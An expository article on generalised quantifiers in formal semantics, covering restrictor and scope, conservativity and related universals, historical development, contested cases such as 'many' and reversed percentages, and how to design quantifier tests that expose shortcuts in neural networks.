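# Generalised quantifiers: restrictor, scope, and tests of whether learned models compose meaning

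## Quantifiers as relations between two sets

In formal semantics, which studies meaning using logic and set theory, a generalised quantifier is the meaning of a determiner, a word such as "every", "some" or "most" that combines with a noun to form a noun phrase. Determiners also include longer expressions such as "at least three" and "more than half of the". The theory treats each determiner as expressing a relation between two sets of individuals. In "most dogs are black", one set contains the dogs and the other contains the black things, and whether the sentence is true depends on how the two sets overlap.

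The theory grew out of mathematical logic in the 1950s and 1960s, and linguists took it up around 1980. Researchers now also use quantified sentences to test whether neural networks trained on text and images work out the meaning of a sentence from its parts, because confusing the two sets, or ignoring one, leads to errors on many such sentences.

### Subjects that name nothing

"Bill weighs 180 pounds" is true if the person "Bill" refers to has the property that the rest of the sentence ascribes. This analysis fails for "everything" and "nobody", which don't refer to individuals. In *Quantifiers*, the philosopher Michael Glanzberg shows that treating such words as standing for properties, or more simply for the sets of things that have those properties, doesn't work either. On that proposal, the sentence is true when every member of the set weighs 180 pounds. This gives the right result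 for "everything", but "nothing" would have to stand for the empty set. Every member of the empty set weighs 180 pounds, because there is no member to be an exception, so "Nothing weighs 180 pounds" would be true whatever things weighed.

Other proposals introduced a special object for the phrase to name, so that "every pig" named a universal pig. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) recounts an objection from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1970 whether this pig would have all colours or none.

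In *On Concept and Object* (1892), the logician Gottlob Frege had already given a more general reason for distrusting such proposals. He considered the sentence "all mammals are land-dwellers". If "all mammals" were a subject in the way "Bill" is, negating the predicate would negate the whole sentence, just as "Bill is not tall" denies "Bill is tall". But "all mammals are land-dwellers" and "all mammals are non-land-dwellers" are both false, since whales do not live on land and dogs do. To deny the first sentence, one has to put "not" before "all". Frege concluded that "all", "any", "no" and "some" express relations between concepts, where a concept is roughly what a predicate stands for.

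The modern theory replaces each concept with the set of things that fall under it. "Nobody is asleep" relates the set of people to the set of sleepers and is true if they have no member in common. "Most dogs are black" is true if the dogs inside the set of black things outnumber the dogs outside it. On this account, "nobody" does not have to name a peculiar person, and "most dogs" does not have to name a peculiar group of dogs.

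### The four regions

The restrictor, written A, is the set named by the noun that the determiner combines with. The scope, written B, is the set named by the rest of the sentence. This differs from the relative scope of two quantifiers in one sentence, which is the order in which they take effect. A and B divide any domain (the collection of things under discussion) into four regions.

Take a domain of ten animals, five dogs and five cats, with A the dogs and B the black animals.

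| Region | Which animals | Numbers | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B (A ∩ B) | black dogs | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| A only (A − B) | dogs that are not black | 4, 5 | 2 |
| B only (B − A) | black cats | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 |
| Neither | cat that is not black | 10 | 1 |

Each determiner is now a condition on the regions. The definitions below are standard, and most appear in the same form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005).

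| Sentence | True when | In this domain |
|---|---|---|
| Every dog is black | A − B is empty | False: dogs 4 and 5 are in it |
| Some dog is black | A ∩ B has at least one member | True: it has three |
| No dog is black | A ∩ B is empty | False: it has three members |
| At least three dogs are black | A ∩ B has three or more members | True: it has exactly three |
| Exactly two dogs are black | A ∩ B has two members | False: it has three |
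| Most dogs are black | A ∩ B has more members than A − B | True: three against two |

"Most" is taken here to mean "more than half of the", the usual idealisation. "Every" depends on the A-only region, "most" depends on how that region compares with the black dogs, and the other four depend only on the black dogs. Repainting the cats would not change any of the six answers, and linguists have proposed that determiners in every language are likewise unaffected by things outside the restrictor.

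Swapping the restrictor and the scope can change whether a sentence is true. "Most black animals are dogs" concerns the same ten animals and the same four regions, but its restrictor is the set of black animals. Three of them are dogs and four are not, so the sentence is false, although "most dogs are black" is true.

If the domain contains no dogs, the restrictor of "every dog is black" is empty, and the sentence is true because there is no dog to be a counterexample. Aristotle would have disagreed, since he accepted the inference from "all A are B" and "all B are C" to "some A are C", which is valid only if "all A are B" implies that there are some As. Modern logicians drop this implication, but they can restore it by requiring that A have a member. The disagreement is therefore about which relation "all" expresses, and both views can treat it as a relation between two sets.

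### "If", "and", and the trouble with "most"

First-order logic, the system that introductory logic courses teach, has two quantifiers: ∀x, "for every thing x", and ∃x, "for some thing x". Both range over the whole domain, and neither has a place for a restrictor. A logician who wants to generalise about dogs must therefore pack the noun and the predicate into a single condition and join them with a connective, and the connective has to change with the determiner:

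- "Some dog is black" becomes ∃x(dog(x) ∧ black(x)): something is a dog and is black.
- "Every dog is black" becomes ∀x(dog(x) → black(x)): everything is such that, if it is a dog, it is black.

Both translations are wrong if the connectives are swapped. ∀x(dog(x) ∧ black(x)) means that every animal in the domain is a black dog, which is false whatever colour the dogs are, because the domain also contains cats. ∃x(dog(x) → black(x)) is true if the domain contains any animal that is not a dog, because logicians count a conditional as true of anything that fails its "if" clause. Cat 10 would make it true even if all five dogs were white.

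For "most", neither connective works. Suppose the logician adds a third symbol, Mx, meaning "for more than half of the things x in the domain". The translation with "and" requires more than half of the ten animals to be black dogs. Only three are, so the formula is false, while "most dogs are black" is true. The translation with "if" requires more than half of the animals to be black if they are dogs. The three black dogs and the five cats meet that condition, so this formula is true, but its agreement with the English sentence is coincidental. If dogs 2 and 3 were white, only one dog in five would be black, and the English sentence would be false. The formula would still be true, because dog 1 and the five cats, six of the ten animals, would satisfy the conditional.

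In his teaching notes *Barwise & Cooper (1981). Generalized Quantifiers and Natural Language*, the linguist Malte Zimmermann (2007) makes the same point with five children and five adults, all of the adults awake. If four of the children are asleep, the "and" translation of "most children are asleep" is false when it should be true. If only one child is asleep, the "if" translation is true when it should be false. The failure of these two formulas does not show that every formula fails, but the semanticist Hackl credits Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper with the stronger result that first-order logic cannot define "most" at all.

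Both formulas go wrong because they count cats. To get the right answer, we remove the cats first and then ask whether more than half of the remaining animals are black. Logicians call this step relativisation. It confines a quantifier that ranges over a whole domain to a subset, which then serves as the restrictor. "Every" and "some" are likewise the relativised versions of ∀ and ∃. Unlike with "most", a well-chosen connective can imitate their restriction, which is presumably why logicians could do without a separate place for the noun for so long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014) draws the corresponding conclusion from "most planets are visible to the naked eye", and treats "most", "many" and "few" as irreducibly two-place.

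### From the words to a truth value

Semanticists want a correct truth condition for the whole sentence and an account of what each word contributes to it. Most of them assume the principle of compositionality, which says that the structure of an expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), defenders of the principle point out that people understand sentences they have never met before, and that someone who understands a few sentences can usually understand others that recombine the same parts. Opponents cite cases in which the meaning of a phrase seems to vary with the speaker's intentions or the setting although the meanings of its parts do not.

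Here, the meaning of a noun or an adjective is the set of things it applies to in a given situation, and the meaning of a sentence is its truth value in that situation. This definition leaves out a lot (two nouns can apply to the same things and still differ in sense), but it is enough for determiners.

English grammar groups the words of the example as [[most dogs] [are black]], and the computation follows this grouping. The computation below uses the ten-animal domain with the original colours. Vertical bars give the number of members in a set, and "λA" is standard notation for "given a set A".

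1. "Dogs" contributes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. "Black" contributes {1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9}, and "are" adds nothing.
2. "Most" contributes a function that takes its two sets one at a time: λA λB. |A ∩ B| > |A − B|.
3. "Most" combines with "dogs". The set of dogs replaces A, which leaves λB. |{1, 2, 3, 4, 5} ∩ B| > |{1, 2, 3, 4, 5} − B|. This is the meaning of "most dogs", and it returns true for any set B that contains at least three of the five dogs.
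4. "Most dogs" combines with "are black". The set of black animals replaces B, the condition becomes 3 > 2, and the function returns true.

To evaluate "every dog is black", one changes only the second step. If the five dogs are exactly the animals that wear collars, then "most animals that wear collars are black" must have the same truth value as "most dogs are black", because step 3 uses the same set in both cases.

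The procedure can still use first-order logic. The *Montague Semantics* entry derives "every man is singing" in the same way, giving "every" the meaning λP λQ ∀x[P(x) → Q(x)]. The arrow, which has no word of its own in the English sentence, is part of the meaning of "every".

### A noun phrase as a set of sets

Step 3 gave "most dogs" a meaning of its own, a function that returns true for some sets and false for others. Equivalently, "most dogs" denotes a set of sets, those for which the function returns true. "Most dogs are black" is true if the set of black animals is one of those sets.

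A domain of five dogs and five cats has 1,024 subsets, counting the empty set and the whole domain. "Every dog" denotes the subsets that contain all five dogs, and there are 32 of these because each cat may be in or out. "No dog" denotes the 32 that contain no dogs, "some dog" the 992 that contain at least one, and "most dogs" the 512 that contain at least three. "No dog" therefore has a definite meaning, distinct from the empty set, even though it had seemed to name nothing.

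Proper names fit the same pattern. If dog 1 is Rex, the noun phrase "Rex" can denote the set of all sets that contain Rex, and "Rex is black" is true if the set of black animals is one of them. Treating names this way is useful because English speakers join names to quantified phrases, as in "John and three professors came to the meeting", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers*. If both phrases denote sets of sets, "and" can select the sets that belong to both. "Rex and most cats are black" is then true if the set of black animals contains Rex and at least three of the five cats. It contains Rex and four cats, so the sentence is true.

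According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Generalized Quantifiers*, Stanley Peters and Dag Westerståhl proved that no compositional semantics could let each noun phrase stand for a simpler object, either an individual or a set of individuals, even in a language whose only noun phrases were "all A" and "some B". A count over the ten animals shows why.

With ten individuals, a noun A can name any of 1,024 sets. Across the possible predicates, the phrases "all A" have 1,024 different patterns of truth and falsity, and so do the phrases "some A". The two groups share only the ten patterns where A has a single member, so there are 2,038 distinct patterns in total. If each phrase had to mean either an individual or a set of individuals, there would be only 1,034 possible meanings, and some phrases with different truth conditions would have to share one. Compositionality rules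 this out, because phrases with the same meaning must give the same truth value when combined with the same predicate. Sets of sets provide enough meanings, since there are 2 to the power of 1,024 of them.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka objected in 1983 that such abstract entities are much less realistic, philosophically and psychologically, than the individuals one began with. The *Montague Semantics* entry answers that the objection mistakes their role. A set of sets describes what "most dogs" contributes to the truth value of a sentence, and the sentence remains about dogs. That seems right about truth conditions, but it leaves open what happens in a speaker's mind, since quite different procedures can compute the same relation.

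### How the theory developed

Aristotle studied "all", "no", "some" and "not all" as expressions that take two terms. He noticed that the terms can be swapped without changing whether the sentence is true for "some" and "no", but not for "all" and "not all". His logic at least implicitly treats these words as expressing relations. His medieval successors focused more on the noun phrase and asked the harder question of what "all men" or "no sailors" signified.

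In 1879 Frege introduced the quantified variables of modern logic, which can be used to define all four of Aristotle's quantifiers. He also formulated the general notion of a second-level concept, one that applies to concepts instead of objects. He did not have the notion of a model, a domain that can vary from one interpretation to the next, and his quantifiers ranged over everything. Later logicians adopted his notation but seem to have been unaware of his general notion of a second-level concept.

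Mostowski (1957), in *On a generalization of quantifiers*, let the domain vary. As Kerkko Luosto explains in *Classifying unary quantifiers*, a quantifier in Mostowski's sense selects certain subsets of each domain, and whether it selects a given subset depends only on how many things are in the subset and how many are not. This definition covers "infinitely many" and "more than half of all things" as well as ∀ and ∃, but each quantifier still takes a single set as input. In 1966 Per Lindström allowed a quantifier to relate two or more sets, or even relations, so the two-place "most" also counts as a generalised quantifier. Both men were interested in logics stronger than first-order logic rather than in English.

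Richard Montague's *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973) gave an explicit grammar and semantics for a fragment of English in which every noun phrase, including names, denotes a set of properties. Montague thus showed how to give a meaning to a phrase such as "a man", which Bertrand Russell had held in 1905 to have no meaning in isolation. But determiners still had no independent meaning in Montague's system. As Zimmermann points out, his grammar's rules inserted "every", "the" and "a" into noun phrases as they built them.

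In their 1981 article "Generalized Quantifiers and Natural Language", Barwise and Cooper gave the determiner a meaning of its own, a function from the noun's set to a set of sets, and so connected Montague's noun phrases with the logicians' relations. They also used this analysis to propose universals, claims about which of the logically possible determiners occur in human languages. Glanzberg dates the beginning of the modern field to their article, another from 1981 by James Higginbotham and Robert May, and one from 1986 by Edward Keenan and Jonathan Stavi. Barwise and Cooper used "quantifier" for the meaning of the whole noun phrase, but many later writers use it for the relation that the determiner expresses.

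## Which relations determiners can express

Known determiners express only some of the possible relations between two sets. For example, linguists know of no language with a determiner like "equi", where "equi dogs are black" would mean that there are exactly as many dogs as black things. Logicians find this relation useful and call it the Härtig quantifier. Linguists describe such gaps by proposing conditions that actual determiners meet and most relations between sets do not.

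### Conservativity, extension and quantitativity

The best-known condition is conservativity. A determiner Q is conservative if, for all sets A and B in any domain:

Q(A, B) if and only if Q(A, A ∩ B)

So we can replace the scope with the part of it that lies inside the restrictor without changing the truth value. In English, the test is to repeat the noun in the predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pair "most students smoke" and "most students are students who smoke", where the second sentence is a clumsy version of the first. "Most" passes because it compares A ∩ B with A − B, and the replacement changes neither set.

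"Equi" is not conservative. If cats 8 and 9 in the ten-animal domain turn white, there are five dogs and five black animals (dogs 1 to 3 and cats 6 and 7), so "equi dogs are black" is true. But "equi dogs are black dogs" is false, because there are five dogs and only three black dogs.

A conservative determiner could still depend on the size of the domain. A second condition, extension, excludes this. If A and B are subsets of M, and M is a subset of a larger domain N, then:

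Q(A, B) in M if and only if Q(A, B) in N

"Every" passes because adding cats to a domain cannot create or remove a dog that is not black. The encyclopedia's invented determiner "evso" fails because it means "every" in domains with fewer than ten members and "some" in larger ones. With the original colours and all ten animals, "evso dog is black" is true because some dog is black. Removing cat 10, which is neither a dog nor black, leaves nine animals and makes the sentence false, because dogs 4 and 5 are not black.

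"Evso" is conservative, because "every" and "some" both are. "Equi" satisfies extension, because newcomers to the domain do not change the size of A or B. So neither condition implies the other. Together they give something stronger:

Q(A, B) in M if and only if Q(A, A ∩ B) in the domain A

Conservativity lets us replace B with A ∩ B. Both sets then lie inside A, so extension lets us shrink the domain to A. Glanzberg, who credits Johan van Benthem with this observation, takes the combined condition to express what people mean when they call a determiner's domain restricted. According to the encyclopedia, the determiners that meet both conditions are exactly the relativised versions of quantifiers over a whole domain.

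Quantitativity is the condition that only numbers matter. Take sets A and B in a domain M, and sets A′ and B′ in a domain M′. If each of the four regions in M has as many members as the corresponding region in M′, then:

Q(A, B) in M if and only if Q(A′, B′) in M′

"At least three" passes this test, but an invented determiner "rexy", which is true when Rex (dog 1) belongs to both A and B, fails it. "Rexy dogs are black" is true in the original domain. If dogs 1 and 4 exchange colours, the sentence becomes false, even though there are still three black dogs and two others. "Rexy" is still conservative and satisfies extension.

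Logicians call quantitativity "isomorphism closure", and Mostowski and Lindström built it into their definitions because they wanted logic to be neutral about its subject matter. Words like "every" and "most" are quantitative, but some phrases that function as determiners are not. The encyclopedia treats "John's" in "John's books were stolen" as a determiner, along with the discontinuous "no … except Mary". If a thief took Mary's three books instead of John's three, the size of every region would stay the same, but the sentence would become false. "John's" is still conservative, since "John's books are books that were stolen" means the same as the original sentence.

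### Intersective determiners

Some determiners depend on even less. A determiner is intersective if its truth value depends only on A ∩ B:

If A ∩ B = A′ ∩ B′, then Q(A, B) if and only if Q(A′, B′)

"Some", "no", "at least five" and "an even number of" are intersective. "Every" and "most" are not, because they depend on A − B.

The two arguments of an intersective determiner can be swapped without changing the truth value. The determiner depends only on A ∩ B, which is the same set as B ∩ A, so Q(A, B) and Q(B, A) are equivalent. For example, "some dogs are black" and "some black animals are dogs" are true in the same situations.

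For conservative determiners the converse holds as well: if swapping never changes the truth value, the determiner is intersective. The proof takes three steps.

1. By conservativity, Q(A, B) is equivalent to Q(A, A ∩ B).
2. By swapping, this is equivalent to Q(A ∩ B, A).
3. By conservativity again, it is equivalent to Q(A ∩ B, A ∩ B), because the part of A inside A ∩ B is A ∩ B itself.

The last formula contains only the set A ∩ B. The proof needs conservativity because a relation can be symmetric without being intersective. For example, "equi", which holds between two sets of the same size, is symmetric but not intersective.

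Most of the determiners that can follow "there are" also let their restrictor and scope swap without changing whether the sentence is true. For example, English speakers accept "there are at least five men in the garden" but reject "there are most men in the garden", and "most" does not allow the swap.

### How many relations remain

Counting the possible relations on a small domain shows how much the conditions exclude. A domain with two members, Rex and Felix, has four subsets: the empty set, {Rex}, {Felix} and {Rex, Felix}. A and B can each be any of these four, which gives 16 pairs of sets. A relation may hold or fail to hold for each pair independently of the others, so there are 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536, relations.

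If two pairs agree on A and on A ∩ B, a conservative relation must hold of both or of neither. For each individual, it therefore matters only whether the individual is outside A, in A but not in B, or in both. Three possibilities each for Rex and Felix give nine combinations, so there are 2⁹ = 512 conservative relations, and "equi" is not one of them.

If the relation is also quantitative, swapping Rex and Felix makes no difference to whether it holds, so it depends only on how many As are outside B and how many are inside B. With two individuals, these numbers can be 0 and 0, 1 and 0, 0 and 1, 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. The relation can hold or fail in each of these six cases, which gives 2 to the power of 6, or 64, relations. Extension does not reduce the count further, because it compares a determiner's behaviour in different domains and this count concerns only one.

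| Members of the domain | All relations | Conservative | Conservative and quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 512 | 64 |
| 3 | about 18 billion billion | 134,217,728 | 1,024 |

The conditions exclude a larger share of the relations as the domain grows, but the number they allow also grows. For ten animals there are 66 possible pairs of numbers, so the conditions allow 2 to the power of 66 relations, which is more than 70 billion billion. The three conditions are therefore far from enough to identify the determiners that people actually use.

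### Determiners as sets of number pairs

Together, the conditions allow a much simpler description of each determiner. Conservativity makes the members of B outside A irrelevant, and extension does the same for things in neither set. That leaves the As outside B and the As inside B, and by quantitativity only their sizes matter. If a is the number of As outside B and b is the number inside B, a determiner is the set of pairs (a, b) for which the sentence is true.

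*Interleaving Logic and Counting* (van Benthem and Icard, 2025) gives the conditions for the three most familiar cases. "All" holds when a = 0, "some" when b is not 0, and "most" when b is greater than a. Semanticists arrange the pairs (a, b) in a triangle called the tree of numbers. Each row below contains the pairs for a given number of As. The leftmost pair has all the As outside B, and each step to the right moves one inside. A plus marks a pair for which the sentence is true.

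| Number of As | Pairs (a, b) | "All" | "Some" | "Most" |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | (0,0) | + | − | − |
| 1 | (1,0) (0,1) | − + | − + | − + |
| 2 | (2,0) (1,1) (0,2) | − − + | − + + | − − + |
| 3 | (3,0) (2,1) (1,2) (0,3) | − − − + | − + + + | − − + + |
| 4 | (4,0) (3,1) (2,2) (1,3) (0,4) | − − − − + | − + + + + | − − − + + |

"All" is true along the right-hand edge of the triangle, including the top, where there are no As. "Some" is true everywhere except on the left-hand edge. "Most" is true to the right of the vertical line through the middle, on which a and b are equal. The five dogs, three of them black, correspond to the pair (2, 3). For each of the three determiners, a sentence about any other situation with that pair, such as five votes of which three are in favour, must have the same truth value as the corresponding sentence about the dogs.

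The triangle also shows some logical properties, such as monotonicity. Each of these determiners is upward monotone in the scope, which means that enlarging B cannot make a true sentence false. So in all three columns, a plus is never followed by a minus further along the row.

### Does conservativity have exceptions?

Barwise and Cooper, and later Keenan and Stavi, proposed that all determiners in all languages are conservative. This is an empirical claim, since logic doesn't prevent a language from having a determiner like "equi". Linguists have looked hard for exceptions.

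"Only" fails the repetition test, but Glanzberg argues that it is not a determiner. "Only dogs bark" is true if everything that barks is a dog, that is, if B is a subset of A, so a barking seal makes it false. But "only dogs are dogs that bark" is true whether or not seals bark. Unlike "every", "only" can stand before a verb phrase, as in "John only talked to Susan", before a name, and before a noun phrase that already has a determiner, as in "only between five and ten students came". Glanzberg's argument succeeds because it relies on where the word can stand and does not presuppose that determiners are conservative.

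The English determiner "more" takes two nouns, as in "more students than professors attended the party", and with two nouns it is conservative. A determiner that meant only that A has more members than B would not be conservative.

"Many" is a harder case for conservativity, because nobody doubts that it combines with nouns as a determiner does. In 1985 Westerståhl discussed the sentence "many Scandinavians have won the Nobel Prize in literature". In the scenario in Romero's *The conservativity of many*, 14 of 81 winners come from Scandinavia. They are a tiny proportion of all Scandinavians, yet people can hear the sentence as true because they are a large share of the winners. On this reading, "many" seems to measure the share of B (the winners) that lies in A (the Scandinavians). That share depends on the number of winners from elsewhere, so the meaning is not conservative.

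Ariel Cohen argued in 2001 that the size of the noun's set matters too, not just the group's share of the winners. Suppose that of 112 prize winners, two come from Andorra, with 60,000 inhabitants, and two from Scandinavia, with 20 million. "Many Andorrans have won" then sounds true and "many Scandinavians have won" sounds doubtful, although each group has the same share of the prizes. Cohen therefore compared the proportion of winners among Scandinavians with the proportion of winners in the world's population.

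Van Benthem and Icard use a condition of the same kind, with the whole domain as the comparison group, and it violates both conservativity and extension. In the original ten-animal domain, 60 per cent of the dogs and 70 per cent of all the animals are black, so "many dogs are black" is false on this reading. If we replace the set of black animals with the set of black dogs, the figure for all the animals falls to 30 per cent and the sentence becomes true. Adding enough white cats to the original domain would also make it true.

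Romero finds that the truth of "many students in this school got an A" depends on how the school's proportion of such students compares with the proportion at each of the other schools, not just with the overall proportion. In her example, a town has 24 schools with 1,000 students each, and 140 students in the town got an A, eight of them at the school in question. The sentence sounds true if most of the schools had five or six such students, but not if most had between six and nine, although the school's proportion and the town's are the same in both cases.

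She replies by dividing "many" into a conservative determiner, which measures the proportion of As that are Bs, and an unpronounced element, which compares this proportion with a standard. Semanticists already assume such an element in "Lucía is tall", which usually means that she is tall for a child of her age. The comparison depends on which word is emphasised. With emphasis on "good", "many faculty children had a good time" compares the proportion of children who had a good time with the proportion who had a bad one. With emphasis on "Scandinavians", the Nobel sentence compares the proportion of winners among Scandinavians with the proportions among people from other regions. The determiner computes each proportion conservatively, and the comparison produces the reversed reading.

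This is a good reply, since adjectives provide independent evidence for the silent element, but it is contested. Bale and Schwarz (2018), in *Reverse proportionality without context dependent standards*, object that accounts based on a standard set by the context systematically fail to generate readings that they should. A later article, *The many readings of many*, responds to a related disagreement over whether the proportion of As matters at all. It derives both versions of the reading and keeps "many" conservative in each. The case for an exception is therefore weak, but the correct analysis of the reversed reading remains open.

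Percentages show the problem most clearly, because German marks the difference grammatically. "Dreißig Prozent der Studierenden arbeiten hier", with the noun in the genitive, means that thirty per cent of the students work here. "Dreißig Prozent Studierende arbeiten hier", without the article or the genitive, means that thirty per cent of the people who work here are students. Pasternak and Sauerland (2022), in *German measurement structures*, confirmed the contrast with a questionnaire and also found the reversed reading in newspapers. English allows the reversed reading in "the company hired thirty percent students", and other researchers have reported it in Korean, French and Mandarin, among other languages.

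Suppose that ten people work here and one of them is a student. The reversed sentence is false, since only ten per cent of the workers are students. If we replace the set of workers with the set of student workers, the sentence becomes true, since a hundred per cent of that set are students and the sentence requires at least thirty. Read as a determiner, "dreißig Prozent" is therefore not conservative in this construction.

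Pasternak and Sauerland deny that the percentage is a determiner there. In their analysis, it moves silently out of the noun phrase to the edge of the sentence. The rest of the sentence then means "at least d students work here", for some number d, and its only determiner is an unpronounced "some", which is conservative. The largest d for which this is true is the number of students who work here, and the largest d that the context allows is the number of people who work here. The percentage gives the first number as a share of the second.

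Stress helps to fix the second number, which is some evidence for the analysis. If a German speaker says that "thirty percent Westphalian students" work here and stresses both "Westphalian" and "students", the claim is that Westphalian students make up thirty per cent of the workers. If the speaker stresses only "Westphalian", the claim is that they make up thirty per cent of the student workers. The noun and verb are the same in both cases, so a fixed relation between two sets could not produce the difference. Korean offers further support, because its speakers put the percentage outside the noun phrase when they intend the reversed reading.

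A rival account, in *When a quantifier is not a quantifier* (2022), treats the percentage as a modifier on a scale, which also avoids positing a non-conservative determiner. The paper reports a questionnaire and a corpus study in which the reversed reading also depended on word order and on the type of predicate. Wilson (2019), in *Constraints on non-conservative readings in English*, credits Romero with an account of bare "many", but considers percentages, fractions and more complex expressions still a challenge.

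The defence of conservativity against percentages is plausible, because percentages measure degrees elsewhere too, as in "the glass is fifty percent full". But if a determiner is any expression that stands before a noun and forms a noun phrase with it, German has a non-conservative one. The defence therefore preserves the universal only as a claim about the structures that linguists infer behind the words. Each of these structures needs its own evidence, because otherwise linguists could explain away any counterexample by positing one.

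*Determiners, Conservativity, Witnesses* (von Fintel and Keenan, 2018) examines a proposed replacement for conservativity, the Witness Set Constraint, and shows that the two are equivalent. Weaker versions of the constraint would allow determiners that no known language has.

### How complex the definitions can be

Billions of relations satisfy the three conditions even in a small domain, yet natural-language determiners have simple definitions. Most require only first-order logic, and the others require comparing the sizes of sets. Walsh (2026), in *The Generalized Quantifiers of Natural Language Are Predicatively Definable*, derives this simplicity from strengthened forms of conservativity and extension.

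Walsh works in second-order logic, where formulas can quantify over sets and relations as well as individuals. Normally "every set" means every subset of the domain, but in a Henkin model it may mean every set in some smaller collection. Walsh therefore strengthens extension to require that the truth value stay the same when one adds individuals to the domain, and also when one adds sets or relations to the collection.

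Walsh proves that, given a suitable background theory, any quantifier meeting this stronger condition has two equivalent definitions. One puts "there are relations such that" before a first-order formula, and the other puts "for all relations" before a first-order formula. Logicians call such quantifiers Δ¹₁-definable, a level just above first-order definability.

For example, on a finite domain, "most dogs are black" is true if each non-black dog can be paired with a different black dog so that at least one black dog is left over. In the ten-animal domain, dog 4 can be paired with dog 1 and dog 5 with dog 2, which leaves dog 3. Equivalently, the sentence is true if no pairing matches each black dog with a different non-black dog. The first definition is a claim that a relation exists, and the second is a claim about all relations.

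Walsh shows, under some further technical assumptions, that if the quantifier is also conservative and true only when its restrictor has members, both definitions can be restricted to individuals in the restrictor and relations among them. For "every", Walsh therefore uses Aristotle's version, which requires at least one A. The definitions can even be first-order, given a background theory that well-orders the domain. This is consistent with first-order logic being unable to define "most", because Walsh proves that "most" meets the strengthened conditions relative to a different theory, which assumes a finite domain.

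The restriction to finite domains matters because two infinite sets can differ in size within a Henkin model merely because it lacks a relation that pairs their members. Adding the relation removes the difference, and Walsh uses this to show that "more … than" violates the strengthened form of extension in some infinite models. People mostly use such words for finite collections, so the restriction excludes few ordinary uses.

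The larger assumption is that the condition should cover Henkin models. Conservativity carries over easily, because one can state it as an equivalence in second-order logic. For extension, Walsh argues that a determiner's truth value should depend on the two sets under discussion and not on which other properties people happen to recognise. This naturally generalises the reason for excluding "evso", but Walsh concedes that the notion of what a sentence is about is hard to make precise, and that speakers would have to switch between narrower and richer stocks of properties much as they switch between topics.

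Sentences such as "most French majors and most Geography majors all respect one another" may be exceptions. On one analysis, they contain a branching quantifier, which selects a majority from each group and requires everyone in one majority to be related to everyone in the other. Some branching quantifiers do not have both kinds of definition. Anyone who considers these quantifiers central to natural language would have to accept a weaker theorem, which guarantees only the definition that begins with "there are relations such that".

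Even where the full theorem applies, it limits how complex determiners can be but does not determine which ones languages have. On finite domains whose individuals are ordered, it implies that every true sentence has a proof that a computer can check efficiently, and so does the denial of every false sentence. A single word meaning "a prime number of" would meet that standard, since one can count the As that are Bs and test whether the number is prime. Walsh does not offer the theorem to explain which meanings get their own words.

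## What would show that a model composes restrictor and scope

A neural network learns "most" from examples rather than from a definition, so researchers have to work out whether it has learned the right relation or only something similar. The theory of determiners helps because researchers can use it to calculate which sentences a network would get wrong if it had learned a different relation.

### The argument for the test

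The reasoning behind quantifier tests has four steps:

1. The truth of a simple quantified sentence depends on the determiner, the restrictor and the scope.
2. With the same content words and the same scene, changing the determiner or exchanging the two sets can change the truth value.
3. On a balanced set of items, a system that ignores the determiner or confuses the sets gets many answers wrong.
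4. A system that gets nearly all of them right is therefore probably combining the determiner with the right set in each slot.

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) points out that English as a whole is probably not quite compositional, and works with a simplified part of it that is assumed to be. Quantifier tests make a similar simplification when they use only literal sentences about countable things.

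"Most dogs are pets" and "most pets are dogs" contain the same four words. A system that uses only which words occur must give both sentences the same answer, even in a scene where one is true and the other false.

The third step depends on what "balanced" means. If each sentence is true in half of its scenes, a system that ignores the scenes gets half the answers right on average. If each scene comes with one true and one false sentence made of the same words, a system that ignores word order also gets half right. Neither kind of balance is sure to catch a system that uses all the information but relates the sets wrongly. To catch one, testers have to work out the answers that the wrong relation would give and choose scenes where those answers are incorrect.

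The fourth step is an inference to the best explanation. Testers can rule out only the wrong relations they have thought of, so a longer list makes the conclusion stronger but can never prove it.

### One scene and three shortcuts

The ten-animal domain from the earlier examples would make a poor test of "most dogs are black". Seven of its animals are black, so a system that ignored the noun and checked whether most of the animals were black would also answer "true". Adding four more white cats removes this agreement, because the scene then has five dogs, three of them black, and nine cats, four of them black.

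The sentence is still true, but three shortcuts now give the answer "false". A shortcut is a way of getting some items right without relating the restrictor to the scope as the determiner requires. The table adds a second scene of 14 animals, where the sentence is false.

| What the system compares with one half | 5 dogs, 3 black; 9 cats, 4 black | 11 dogs, 5 black; 3 cats, all black |
|---|---|---|
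| Share of the dogs that are black (correct) | 3/5: true | 5/11: false |
| Share of the black animals that are dogs (slots swapped) | 3/7: false | 5/8: true |
| Share of all the animals that are black (noun ignored) | 7/14: false | 8/14: true |
| Share of all the animals that are black dogs | 3/14: false | 5/14: false |

The second scene is necessary because a system that always answered "true" would pass the first. It also catches a system that treats "most" as "some". The last shortcut is another form of the faulty "and" translation of "most". It never answers "true" when the right answer is "false", because if black dogs make up more than half of all the animals, they must also make up more than half of the dogs. Only true sentences can therefore reveal this shortcut.

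Randomly chosen scenes often fail to expose the shortcuts. Suppose there are always five dogs and nine cats, but the number of black dogs ranges from none to five and the number of black cats from none to nine. "Most dogs are black" is true in half of the 60 possible arrangements. A system that swaps the restrictor and scope gives the right answer in 39 of them (65 per cent), as does a system that ignores the noun. All three shortcuts fail together in only two arrangements, those with three black dogs and either three or four black cats. On a test that used each arrangement once, a system could therefore score well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing without distinguishing the restrictor from the scope.

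Intersective determiners such as "some", "no" and "at least three" cannot reveal a swap, because exchanging their two sets never changes the truth value. A system that swaps the slots gives the right answer in all 60 arrangements, and would do so in any larger test. These determiners can still show that a system ignores the noun. For example, "At least four dogs are black" is false in the first scene, but a system that ignores "dogs" would judge it true because seven of the animals are black.

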